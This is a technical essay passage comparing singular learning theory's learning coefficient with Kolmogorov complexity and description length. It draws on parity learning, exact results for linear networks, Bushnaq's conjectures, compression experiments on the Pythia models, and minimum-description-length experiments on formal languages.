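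Some of these groups pose a more basic obstacle than sharpness to answering in one pass. One example is the group of even rearrangements of five objects. A program can also multiply its elements with a short loop, but He and colleagues, relying on a result about circuits, conclude that no transformer can do better than guessing on long inputs in a fixed number of passes. For parity, suitable weights do exist, so the difficulty is finding and keeping them.

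Even extra symbols with no content can help a network that trains with them. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) found that two-layer transformers with causal masking could learn parity when filler symbols followed the input, but appeared unable to learn it without them. Causal masking, which most language models use, gives each position access only to itself and earlier positions. Without filler, only the last position has access to the whole string. The filler positions also have access to all of it, so they can share the computation. This does not conflict with the results of He and colleagues, whose networks had learned to use written steps and then lost them.

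Hahn and Rofin prove their geometric result only for transformers without causal masking and leave the masked case open. The one-layer result of Kozachinskiy and colleagues holds with or without masking.

Networks can also learn to stop writing down the steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a network first computes the parity of a hidden subset of bits by combining pairs of bits, then pairs of those results, and so on, writing down the result each time. A curriculum gradually replaces the written results with blank symbols, so the network has to carry out the same steps internally. The parity of a hidden subset is hard for learners that rely on noisy averages, but *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the condition for this hardness excludes parity on all the bits.

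Sensitivity does not explain every failure of this kind. In one small planning task, a language model sees a star-shaped graph as a shuffled list of connections and has to choose the arm that leads to a given endpoint. Arvid Frydenlund had conjectured that the task is hard because the answer is sensitive to a single symbol, the name of the endpoint, but he found little evidence for this in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). Standard models could learn the task after small changes to their training, such as hiding some of the earlier symbols in the correct answer, which stopped them from relying on a shortcut.

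### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a string one bit at a time and updates an internal state with the same weights at every step. To compute parity, it needs only a state that flips whenever the next bit is 1. This state serves the same purpose as the intermediate steps a transformer writes out. Hahn and Rofin cite earlier experiments in which recurrent networks learned parity easily and still computed it correctly on longer strings. They speculate that the difficulty affects any network that processes its whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

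This seems to conflict with Shoshani and Shamir's conjecture that parity is hard for a very broad class of architectures to learn. The explanation may be that training on strings of many lengths includes short ones, which act as easier examples. But parity's program cannot explain why long parity solutions in transformers are brittle, since the recurrent network computes the same function.

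## How the learning coefficient changes with architecture and data

A recurrent network and a transformer can both compute parity, but their learning coefficients λ can differ even though the shortest program for parity is the same. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse called it a "type error" to describe a function as having a low λ, because the same function can have a low λ in one architecture and a high one in another. Jesse Hoogland replied that the same complaint applies to Kolmogorov complexity K, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

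K depends much less on the choice of universal machine than λ does on the architecture. By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant c, which is the same for every function, so it can reverse the order of two functions only if their values of K differ by no more than 2c. Changing the architecture can raise λ a lot for one function and leave it unchanged for another. The clearest examples are linear networks, one of the few kinds for which mathematicians know λ exactly.

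### Linear networks with two inputs and two outputs

A network with two inputs, H hidden units, two outputs and no biases or activation functions computes a linear map BA. It multiplies the input by a matrix A, then multiplies the result by a matrix B. The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. The zero map has rank 0, a map that sends the whole plane onto a line has rank 1, and the identity has rank 2. The rank of BA cannot exceed H, so a network with one hidden unit cannot compute the identity.

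Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe worked out λ and the multiplicity m for all two-layer linear networks in 2005, and Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, give the formula in full. For d inputs, d outputs and a target map of rank r, it becomes

λ = d²/2 − (2d − H − r)²/8

as long as H + r is at most 2d. If H + r is odd, λ is 1/8 higher and m is 2. Otherwise m is 1. If H + r is more than 2d, λ is d²/2 and m is 1. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), which rederives some of these values by another method, assumes non-degenerate inputs, which vary in every direction. The table gives the results for d = 2.

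| Map | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero map | λ = 1, m = 2 | λ = 3/2, m = 1 | λ = 2, m = 2 | λ = 2, m = 1 |
| Any map of rank 1 | λ = 3/2, m = 1 | λ = 2, m = 2 | λ = 2, m = 1 | λ = 2, m = 1 |
| Any map of rank 2 | impossible | λ = 2, m = 1 | λ = 2, m = 1 | λ = 2, m = 1 |

Adding a second hidden unit raises λ by 1/2 for both kinds of map that the one-unit network can compute, much as switching to a new universal machine might add a constant to K. Adding a third unit raises λ by 1/2 for the zero map and leaves it unchanged for the others. All three kinds of map then have the same λ, so the extra width removes the preference for low rank.

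BA has four entries, so computing a particular map puts four conditions on the weights. If these are independent, each adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 2. But sometimes fewer are enough. With one hidden unit, setting its two incoming weights to zero makes all four entries zero, so the zero map needs only two conditions. With two units, the zero map needs three. One confines the hidden units' joint activity to a line, and the other two make both outputs zero everywhere on that line. With three units, every way of computing the zero map takes at least four conditions.

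Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, show that for linear networks of any depth, λ is exactly half the codimension of the solution set. The codimension is the smallest number of independent conditions that define a part of the set. In other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For the loss w⁴, for example, the solution w = 0 is a single condition, so the bound is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. Because deep linear networks reach the bound, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular".

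At H = 3 the zero map still has a higher multiplicity, which gives it an advantage of 2.6 nats at a million examples, but this advantage disappears at H = 4. The constants in the volume law can still differ between maps. For example, they give more volume to maps with small entries, because products of random matrices cluster around zero. For larger d, λ is the same for every rank once H reaches 2d − 1, which is 199 hidden units for 100 inputs and 100 outputs.

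Width does not always have this effect in nonlinear networks. By Kurumadani's formula for tanh networks with one input, in a network of 103 units, a function that needs three units has a λ of 8, and a function that needs four has a λ of about 8.97. The function that needs fewer units is therefore still preferred when the network has about a hundred spare units.

### Depth, biases and the order of layers

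Adding layers can strengthen the preference for low rank. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) extends the exact results to deep linear networks with biases and concludes that λ falls as the number of layers grows. The next table shows how much it falls in networks without biases where every layer has 100 units.

| Weight matrices | λ, zero map | λ, rank 50 | λ, rank 100 |
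|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3,750 | 4,687.5 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 2,750 | 4,437.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 2,525 | 4,387.5 | 5,000 |

Depth cuts λ almost in half for the zero map but doesn't change it for maps of full rank. According to Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula, λ stops falling once a network has as many weight matrices as units per layer. Depth also makes no difference if every hidden layer has at least 200 units, since λ is then 5,000 for every map. Aoyagi's conclusion therefore holds only for maps below full rank in networks that are neither too wide nor already very deep.

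Even where λ is lower for matrices of low rank, it is not lower for matrices with short programs. In the network with two matrices, the identity has λ = 5,000, the same as a random invertible matrix with 10,000 arbitrary entries. A random matrix of rank 1 has a lower λ than the identity, 3,775, although specifying it takes 199 arbitrary numbers and a program for the identity takes one line.

Some architecture changes do affect λ equally for all functions. Aoyagi's formula shows that adding biases to every layer of a linear network raises λ by half the number of outputs, whatever map the network computes. The hidden biases only shift the output, and the output biases can cancel that shift, so together they add one condition per output.

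Changing the order of the hidden layers does not change λ, which Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found surprising. For example, a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and hidden layers of 10, 200 and 50 units has 18,000 weights. Reordering the hidden layers to 10, 50 and 200 units increases the number of weights to 31,500, but λ stays the same for every map.

### Hoogland's conjecture

Hoogland replied to Skalse that only relative complexity matters. On this view, an architecture is like a universal machine, and its generic symmetries can shift λ by any constant, so one should compare a function's λ with the highest λ in the same architecture. But the table for two inputs and two outputs shows that this relative λ also depends on the architecture. The zero map's λ is 1/2 below the maximum with one or two hidden units and equal to the maximum with three.

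Hoogland also offered what he called a "wild conjecture" about two model classes. If λ₁ and λ₂ are their learning coefficients for the same data distribution, then

−c < f(λ₁) < f(λ₂) < c

for some monotone function f and a constant c. Skalse asked whether this was trivially true, since λ has a minimum and a maximum within each class. Hoogland suggested requiring f to range over all the real numbers, but that isn't enough. The function f(x) = x meets the requirement and still stays between fixed bounds on the values that λ can take in two given models. What remains is the middle inequality, which requires λ to be lower in the first class for every distribution. This already fails for two and three hidden units, because maps of rank 1 have λ = 2 in both networks.

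A more useful version would say that an increasing function converts λ in one architecture into λ in another, so that functions keep their order when ranked by λ. Linear networks do not satisfy this version either. With two hidden units, λ is 3/2 for the zero map and 2 for the identity, but with three hidden units it is 2 for both, so the order is lost. No function of any kind can convert the three-unit values back, because it would have to turn 2 into both 3/2 and 2.

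The order of the λs never reverses in these networks, since a map of lower rank never has a higher λ than a map of higher rank. A non-decreasing function could therefore convert the λs for two units into those for three, but it would turn every λ into 2. The order does reverse in other models. In the polynomial model with powers, λ is 1.54 for the constant 1 and 1.14 for x⁴, and reversing the exponents, so that θ₀ has the first power and θ₄ the fifth, swaps the two values. Hoogland might exclude such models as unlike neural networks, but the conjecture would then need a condition specifying which architectures it covers.

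### A bound that covers both programs and weights

Bushnaq's (2025) post *From SLT to AIT* compares program length and degeneracy by deriving the same kind of bound for two Bayesian learners, one that learns over programs and one that learns over weights. Both predict yes-or-no labels, and each learner's loss is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels using its predictions.

The first learner uses a universal machine with limited time and memory, and gives equal prior probability to every program of T bits. If a 500-bit program predicts the labels well and T is 10,000, the other 9,500 bits can be anything, because the machine never uses them. So at least a fraction 2^(−500) of all T-bit programs make the same predictions, and the learner's total loss exceeds that of the 500-bit program by at most 500 bits, however many examples there are. Short programs are more degenerate on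 this machine because they leave more bits unused.

Bushnaq's other learner has a uniform prior over the weights in a box. Let w* be any setting of the weights, and consider all settings whose log-probabilities agree with those of w* to within ε bits, for every possible input and label. If these settings make up a share V of the box, let C(w*, ε) = log₂(1/V). For any sequence of n inputs,

expected total loss ≤ C(w*, ε) + nε + expected total loss of w*

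To prove this, Bushnaq writes the learner's total loss as minus the log of the joint probability of all n labels, averaged over the settings in the box. Dropping the contribution of settings outside the region around w* can only lower that average. Inside the region, the probability of the labels under each setting is at least 2^(−nε) times their probability under w*. Taking logarithms gives the three terms.

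Singular learning theory assumes that training and test inputs come independently from the same distribution, but Bushnaq's bound does not. In Bushnaq's example, a classifier learns to recognise animals in outdoor photographs and then has to recognise them in indoor ones. λ for the outdoor photographs does not measure how precisely the weights must be set to classify the indoor ones correctly, whereas C covers both sets of photographs.

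If w* gives the true probabilities, C is at least as large as λ, the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory. Weights that match w* to within ε on every input also match it to within ε on average, so the region used to define C lies inside the region used to define λ. A later revision of *From SLT to AIT* therefore says that C should be at least as large as λ, and raises the question of how much larger it is.

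Bushnaq also asks whether C grows like λ′·log₂(1/ε) for some λ′ similar to λ. In a typical regular model with d weights, λ′ would be d, twice the value of λ, because a small change in the weights changes the log-probabilities in proportion to its size but the average loss in proportion to its square. Any estimate of how many bits it takes to be right on unfamiliar inputs would have to allow for this factor of two, which does not arise from the inputs being unfamiliar.

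### Bushnaq's two conjectures

For programs, switching from one universal machine to another adds at most the length of an interpreter to the bound, provided the new machine has somewhat more time and memory. Bushnaq asks whether switching from programs to a neural network, or the reverse, adds as little to the bound.

The first conjecture is that learning over programs is never much worse than learning over the weights of a network. The extra loss would be at most the sum of C(w*, ε), the length of a description of the architecture, and small terms for limited precision. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true. One reason to expect it is that a program can begin with code that simulates the network and then read its remaining bits as weights. Random programs with this beginning simulate networks with random weights, and a fraction of about 2^(−C) of them land in the region around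 w*. This argument also works on a machine with limited time, because it does not require the slow search through all weight settings that the coding bound relies on.

The second conjecture is that learning over weights is never much worse than learning over programs. The extra loss is at most the program's length, plus a fixed term for building the machine inside the network and a small term for limited precision. Bushnaq labels this "likely false" for arbitrary architectures. A family of polynomials counts as an architecture here, but it cannot imitate a general computer. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps can. Bushnaq at first thought this ability would be enough to prove the conjecture, but could not complete the proof for transformers.

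A comment under *From SLT to AIT* explains where the proof fails. Bushnaq tried to store each bit of a program in one ReLU unit, which leaves many units unused when the program is short. A very negative bias keeps an unused unit switched off, and its other weights can then take almost any value, provided they don't outweigh the bias. But the bias itself is still restricted. If it has to stay in the lowest quarter of its range, each unused unit takes two bits to specify, whereas an unused bit on the universal machine takes none.

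Bushnaq's attempts to prove the conjecture have all ended with the program length multiplied by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, a 1,000-bit program would need 500 extra bits and a million-bit program 500,000, so no fixed constant could bound the excess. Storing programs inefficiently would not matter if the unused part of the weights could vary freely. Using every bit of every remaining weight to store the program would also be enough, but Bushnaq thinks that may be even harder. Bushnaq had not tried to prove the conjecture for recurrent networks.

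If both conjectures held for some architecture, replacing programs with that network would make little more difference than replacing one programming language with another. No one has yet proved the second conjecture for any realistic network.

### The effect of the inputs

λ can also change when the architecture stays the same and the data change. Take the linear network with two inputs and two hidden units. If the inputs vary over the whole plane, λ is 3/2 for the zero map and 2 for the identity. If all the inputs lie on one line, the data test the map in only one direction, and the general formula gives λ = 1 for both. Restricting the inputs has removed the preference for the zero map, just as an extra hidden unit did.

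The programs for the zero map and the identity are the same as before, because K for a given function does not depend on any data. Looking for a shorter program that is correct only on the line would be a different problem.

The learning coefficient λ depends much less on how often each input occurs than on which inputs can occur. Aoyagi proves that, when the output is a polynomial in the inputs, any continuous positive density over a region with nonzero volume gives the same λ. The average squared error always lies between two fixed multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, so the density can affect only the constant in the volume law. For example, a linear network has the same λ whether its inputs come from a tiny square or a large one.

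For ReLU networks the range of the inputs does matter. Aoyagi's example is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1)

If x₁ and x₂ are never negative, the second unit never switches on and adds nothing to the learning coefficient λ. Each active unit has four weights and one rescaling, so it adds 3/2. λ is therefore 3 when the inputs range from −3 to 3, but 3/2 when they range from 0 to 3.

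Discrete inputs can also lower λ, as they do for the counting network that computes parity. Bushnaq's C depends on the possible inputs too. If an image classifier will never receive images above a certain brightness, one can leave them out when defining C, which may reduce it.

### The effect of the tolerance

λ describes what happens as the tolerance on the loss goes to zero, and at a larger tolerance the volume can shrink at a different rate. Suppose the linear network with two hidden units has to multiply both inputs by 0.001. This map has rank 2, so λ is 2. But the zero map gets it wrong by only 0.000002 in total squared error if each input has an average square of 1. At tolerances well above that, the network cannot distinguish the two maps, and the volume shrinks with an exponent close to 3/2. The exponent approaches 2 only at much smaller tolerances.

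The relevant tolerance ε for a Bayesian learner is about 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so the learner would treat this map much like the zero map until it had seen on the order of a million examples. Singular learning theory ties ε to n in this way, whereas Bushnaq leaves ε free so that the bound applies to any amount of data.

In practice, an estimate of λ may describe the loss only at a particular scale. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns against assuming by default that the theory's predictions describe Bayesian learning, and asks which learning problems, regimes and scales they hold for. It also points out that results from an idealised limit often hold much earlier than the worst case would suggest.

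Estimating λ from limited data adds further error. For a linear network with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a map of rank 3, Liu and Suzuki estimated λ at 6.33; the exact value is 6. Their method's error shrinks roughly as 1/√(log n), where n is the number of examples, so increasing n from a thousand to a million reduces the error by only about 30%.

K does not depend on an error tolerance, because it refers to a program that computes the function exactly. The shortest program for an approximation can change with the required accuracy. For example, a program that outputs zero can approximate multiplying by 0.001 if errors of a thousandth don't matter. But the length of the shortest approximating program does not determine how fast the volume of weights shrinks as the tolerance decreases.

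### How much the constant in K matters

One objection is that K's independence of the machine is of little practical use, because the constant can be larger than any difference people care about. If an interpreter takes 10 kilobytes, the invariance theorem allows K to change by 80,000 bits between machines. We then can't use the theorem to determine which of two simple linear maps on the plane is simpler, since their programs are far shorter than that, or to compare two goals of an AI system whose descriptions differ by 50 bits. Bushnaq judges the constant to be typically small for the machines people would usually consider, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

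Description lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant fixed in advance, so a large enough gap will always exceed it. A random d × d matrix with 10 bits per entry takes about 10d² bits to describe, while the zero map takes little more than the bits needed to specify d. With d = 100, the gap is about 100,000 bits, which might not be enough to guarantee the same order on every pair of machines. With d = 1,000, it is about 10 million bits, far more than any ordinary interpreter could account for.

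Changing a network's width can affect λ by different amounts for different functions, and the gap between those amounts can grow without limit as the problem gets larger. In a two-layer linear network with d hidden units, λ for an invertible matrix exceeds λ for the zero map by about d²/8. With 2d − 1 hidden units, the two values are equal for every d, so no single constant bounds the effect of width on their difference for all d.

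λ does have the advantage of being an exact number for a given architecture, function and data distribution, with no unknown constant. But using it to choose a model can require knowing the answer already. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) describes the difficulty for statisticians who want to find the rank of an unknown linear map. They would like to penalise each candidate rank by its λ, but λ depends on the rank of the true map as well as on the rank the model allows.

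## Description length with the architecture given and without it

The learning coefficient λ and the Kolmogorov complexity K describe the lengths of messages to different receivers. For λ, the receiver already has the network's architecture and needs only enough information to find good weights, and λ determines how fast that message grows with the amount of data. K is the length of the shortest complete program, which is what a receiver needs if it has only a universal machine.

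Which function has the shorter description can depend on whether the receiver already has the architecture, as in the model with a random polynomial R built in. Given the architecture and a million examples, describing good weights takes about λ log₂ n bits, ignoring constants, which is 332 bits for R and 997 bits for the zero function. Without the architecture, the zero function takes a line of code, while R takes about 1,000 bits because it has 100 coefficients and a million examples justify about ten bits for each.

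### A code for a receiver who has the architecture

A two-part code first describes a model and then the data given that model. The second part is short if the model predicts well, since an outcome with predicted probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Urdshals and colleagues prove that when sender and receiver share an architecture, there is a two-part code whose total length exceeds the ideal by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

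plus a remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The ideal is the length they could reach if both already knew the true distribution of the data. The excess matches the complexity terms in the free energy formula. The code works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance ε proportional to 1/n.
2. List finitely many distributions, so that everything the network can express lies within ε of a listed one. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra length per example from using the wrong distribution.
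3. Give each listed distribution a code word of length log(1/V), where V is the share of the weight space that comes within ε of it.
4. Find the distribution that fits the data best, send the code word of the nearest listed one, and then send the data encoded with it.

V shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so at a tolerance of ε = 1/n the code word has length about λ log n. A much smaller tolerance would lengthen the code words without shortening the encoded data, because n examples are too few to distinguish such similar distributions. A tolerance g times larger would shorten the code word by only about λ log g, but could lengthen the encoded data by about g.

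The theorem assumes independent examples, a network that can express the true distribution exactly, and a fixed minimum probability for every outcome. Urdshals and colleagues consider independence a severe restriction for language, but think it is reasonable to treat each block of training text as one example.

Their code assigns short code words to distributions that occupy a lot of weight space, whether or not a short program computes them. For example, λ is about 499,500 for the network that computes the parity of 1,000 bits by counting ones. With a billion examples, describing weights near that solution takes about 15 million bits (again ignoring constants), although a program for parity takes a few lines.

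### Compressing the Pythia models

Practical compression often rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that if a network has d weights and may lose at most ε in accuracy, each weight needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits. They get this by requiring a cell of the rounding grid to have no more volume than the region of weights that stays within that limit.

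A cell can meet that condition and still extend outside the region. For two weights x and y with the loss x², λ is 1/2 and the formula gives ¼·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But x needs twice that many bits, and a uniform grid uses just as many for y, which has no effect on the loss. Uniform rounding therefore doesn't fully exploit the degeneracy, and experiments must determine whether λ predicts how many bits it needs.

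The experiments used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. For each model, Urdshals and colleagues took copies saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, estimated λ for each copy, and measured how far they could compress it before the loss rose by 0.5.

| Compression method | How it related to the estimated λ |
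|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimise the loss | Linear over selected training steps, with R² of at least 0.98 |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Harder to compress as λ rose, but less linear |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly harder as λ rose, but levelled off late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly tolerated less noise as λ rose |
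| Adding noise of the same size to every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads and retraining | Results too irregular to compare with λ |

The fits for rounding are impressive, but they exclude some training steps. λ and the difficulty of compression also rose during training, so each would correlate with anything else that rose steadily. Urdshals and colleagues note that the curves look similar when plotted against the training step. Comparing networks with different λ at the same stage of training would be a stronger test.

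The amounts don't match the formula either. With estimates of λ in the hundreds and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per weight for the smallest model, whereas the rounding method uses at least two bits. Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates probably differ from the true values. The estimates depend on a temperature setting, and the theoretically recommended value was too small for stable results. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare each model only with itself, at fixed settings.

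Within one architecture, the estimated λ tracks how well a network withstands rounding and several other kinds of compression. This is not evidence about program length, because rounding treats every weight separately. A matrix whose entries follow a simple pattern takes as many bits as one with the same values in random order.

### A code for a receiver who has only a universal machine

A different code for the weights could take advantage of such patterns. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, call a two-part code universal if, for every dataset, its shortest message is at most a constant longer than the shortest message in any other two-part code. The constant cannot depend on the data. Up to such a constant, the shortest message has length

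min over f of [K(f) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, f)]

The guarantee holds because one universal machine can simulate another, as in the invariance theorem. The model class must be able to compute every computable function, and at least one setting that computes f must have a code word of about K(f) bits.

No finite network can compute every function, so Shaw and colleagues consider families of transformers with growing limits on time and memory. They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if each code does as well, up to a constant, as the shortest programs that run within its limits. They prove that such families exist by converting programs into weights. A series of learned vectors in front of the input holds the program, one bit per vector, and the other weights emulate a Turing machine that runs it. A prior that assigns probability 2^(−ℓ) to the weights encoding a program of ℓ bits,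 and zero to all other weights, gives an asymptotically optimal family of codes.

This first proof explicitly builds program length into the prior. Shaw and colleagues also prove the result for a more flexible prior, which draws each weight independently from a mixture of bell curves. For the vectors that hold the program, the mixture has two narrow peaks, at −1 and +1, so specifying one program bit takes one bit. Vectors beyond the end of the program can stay random and add nothing to the description length.

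Shaw and colleagues fit the prior to the construction so that unused weights add nothing to the description length, which Bushnaq could not do. Their result doesn't settle Bushnaq's second conjecture, because that conjecture concerns a uniform prior.

Their prior also satisfies the half of Levin's theorem that ordinary random weights do not. If its peaks are narrow and fixed, a random draw produces a working interpreter with some fixed probability, and the remaining random weights then form a random program. Every function with a short and fast enough program therefore gets a large share of the prior.

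### What common compression methods are missing

Shaw and colleagues use the same construction to compare more familiar ways of encoding weights. In the table, ℓ is the length of the program, S is the memory limit and T is the time limit. Each row gives an upper bound, up to a constant, on the description length of the weights.

| Code for the weights | Upper bound in bits |
|---|---|
| Rounded weights, adjustable space for the program, same weights in every layer | ℓ + log₂ S |
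| The same without rounding | a multiple of ℓ, plus log₂ S |
| Also without adjustable space | a multiple of S |
| Also with separate weights in every layer | a multiple of S plus a multiple of T |

For a 1,000-bit program in a network with room for a million bits, the first bound is about 1,020 bits and the third is at least a million. The last row corresponds to the usual practice of counting parameters, where the description length depends on the size of the network and not on the program it runs.

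Rounding matters because a prior with a single broad peak stores bits inefficiently. Suppose the sign of a weight stores one bit, the prior is a standard normal distribution, and the sender may specify the weight approximately, as another normal distribution. Getting the sign right 99.9% of the time then takes at least 1.7 bits, and greater reliability takes more. A prior with two narrow peaks reduces this to one bit.

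The number of weights also depends on where the network stores the program. Shaw and colleagues describe another construction that stores it in the transformer's ordinary weight matrices, and there the number of weights grows as ℓ². The matrices are highly structured, but their rank grows with ℓ, so replacing them with products of smaller matrices wouldn't save much.

### Parity with a description-length objective

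To make such a code trainable, Shaw and colleagues give each weight a normal distribution instead of a single value. A weight's code length is the divergence of its distribution from the prior, so weights that need little precision take few bits. Training minimises the combined code length of the weights and labels, and also adjusts the peaks of the prior. Excluding the bits needed to describe the prior, this total is at least the free energy under the same prior. The objective therefore still favours solutions where good weights have a large share of the prior probability, as in the first code, but the prior can now give that share to short programs.

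Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity, a task where, as Hahn and Rofin showed, transformer solutions become brittle as strings get longer. They trained 42-layer transformers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. They also hand-built a solution in which each layer moves to the next bit and flips a running answer if that bit is 1.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
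|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data only | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Both randomly initialised networks fitted the training data perfectly but did only slightly better than chance on longer strings. The hand-built solution scores far better on the objective, with a total length about 3,000 times shorter, but training didn't find it. The network that training found doesn't compress the data, since its total length is no less than the 100,000 bits needed to send the 100,000 labels directly.

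The numbers in the table come from training with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the description-length objective produced a network that did not fit the training data and was right on 49.6% of the longer strings.

Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network, with four inputs and 16 hidden units, that had to copy four bits to its output. A hand-built solution took 99 bits in total, while the best result from random starting weights took 337. When the bits needed to describe the weights were counted in full, training from random weights produced a network that barely fit the data. It used three bits for the weights and got 54% of the answers right.

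In the small network, the learned prior had collapsed to a single broad peak, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. Narrow peaks save bits only if many weights are already near them, and training does little to move weights there until the peaks exist. Shaw and colleagues call this collapse one possible cause of the failure and suggest training methods that discourage it. They did not show that it also explains the failure on parity. The hand-built parity network also does not emulate a Turing machine, so the experiment tests the flexible prior and not the construction in the proof.

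### A correct network that ordinary training would leave

The parity test points to a problem with the search, but experiments on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, point to a problem with the usual objectives. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies the language whose strings have some number n of a's followed by the same number of b's. Lan and colleagues built an LSTM, a recurrent network with a separate memory, that counts the a's and subtracts the b's. It predicts the next symbol correctly for every n.

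They then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings with n up to 21. The network with the lowest validation loss was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73 it accepted strings with one b too few, and over all n up to 1,500 it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

Description length is measured by writing each weight as a fraction and encoding its numerator and denominator. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, while a fraction with a large numerator or denominator takes many more. The lowest description length near the hand-built network was about 3,920 bits, compared with 5,880 near the best trained network. The two networks fit the data about equally well, so the difference comes mainly from the trained network's more complicated weights.

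The usual penalties reverse this order. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, and L1 the sum of their absolute values. With the weakest L2 penalty tested, the lowest loss was about 37,200 near the hand-built network and 42 near the trained one. This is partly because the hand-built network uses large weights, many of them 127 or more, to keep its memory stable. The penalty was still far larger than the prediction loss of about 0.36, so the result is weak evidence about milder penalties. Removing the penalty wouldn't make the correct network an optimum either, because another network can always fit the chance patterns in a finite sample slightly better.

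Lan and colleagues also found that the hand-built network had the shortest description in its neighbourhood. That part of the test is easy to pass, because almost any small random change turns a simple fraction into a complicated one. An incorrect network with simple weights could therefore pass as well. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only part of the weight space.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six languages and a more flexible kind of recurrent network. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes networks at random and keeps the better ones, and included a correct network in the starting population. The table shows how much the selected network's test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum.

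| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, then n b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| n a's, n b's, then n c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

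Minimizing description length worked best on every language, although it didn't always keep the correct network. For parentheses and brackets, the selected network was 252 bits shorter than the correct one but took nine more bits to encode the training data. With more data, the small loss in accuracy would have added more bits, and the correct network could have been selected. When the algorithm could change the weights but not the layout, the selected network stayed at the optimum for this language.

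The shortest rule that fits the training data can also fail outside it. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study an ideal learner that always picks the shortest consistent rule. If a model solves a problem by writing out the steps of its subproblems, and an intermediate value always equals the final answer in training, then copying that value is a shorter rule than solving the problem. They prove that such a learner can be perfect on complete solutions like those in training and still fail when it has to solve a subproblem separately. Since the learner always finds the shortest rule, this failure comes from its preference for short rules and not from difficulty searching for them.

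Gradient descent cannot minimise the description length that Abudy and colleagues use, because that length jumps from one fraction to the next. They therefore started gradient descent from correct networks for three of the languages, using only the usual objectives. Test loss got worse every time, though often only slightly. For matched parentheses, the gap rose from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. They conclude that a better optimiser cannot make up for the wrong objective.

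Shaw and colleagues' parity test suggests that a better objective is not enough either. The correct network has to be an optimum of that objective, and the search has to reach it. Abudy and colleagues tested only the first requirement, since every search started with a correct network available. Lan and colleagues report that an earlier evolutionary search found correct networks for some simple languages by minimising description length, so a search can sometimes meet the second requirement when the networks are very small.

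### Small weights and short programs

Lan, Abudy and their colleagues object to L1 and L2 penalties partly because a small weight can hold a lot of information in its later digits. Limiting the precision of the weights prevents this. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, with that limit, a penalty on weight size approximately measures program length, at least for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and can extend their working memory.

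Musat considers networks whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step δ. For any computable function f, some network of this kind computes f with the smallest sum of the p-th powers of its weights' sizes, measured in units of δ. The ratio of this minimum sum to K(f)/log₂ K(f) approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

When the nonzero weights are all δ or −δ, the sum counts them. Each weight's value holds only a few bits, but specifying its position takes about log₂ N bits when there are N nonzero weights. The N weights can therefore hold about N log₂ N bits of program, so a program of K bits needs about K/log₂ K of them. Musat shows that a network can use nearly all of this capacity and that none can exceed it by much. For a million-bit program, the leading term gives about 50,000 nonzero weights.

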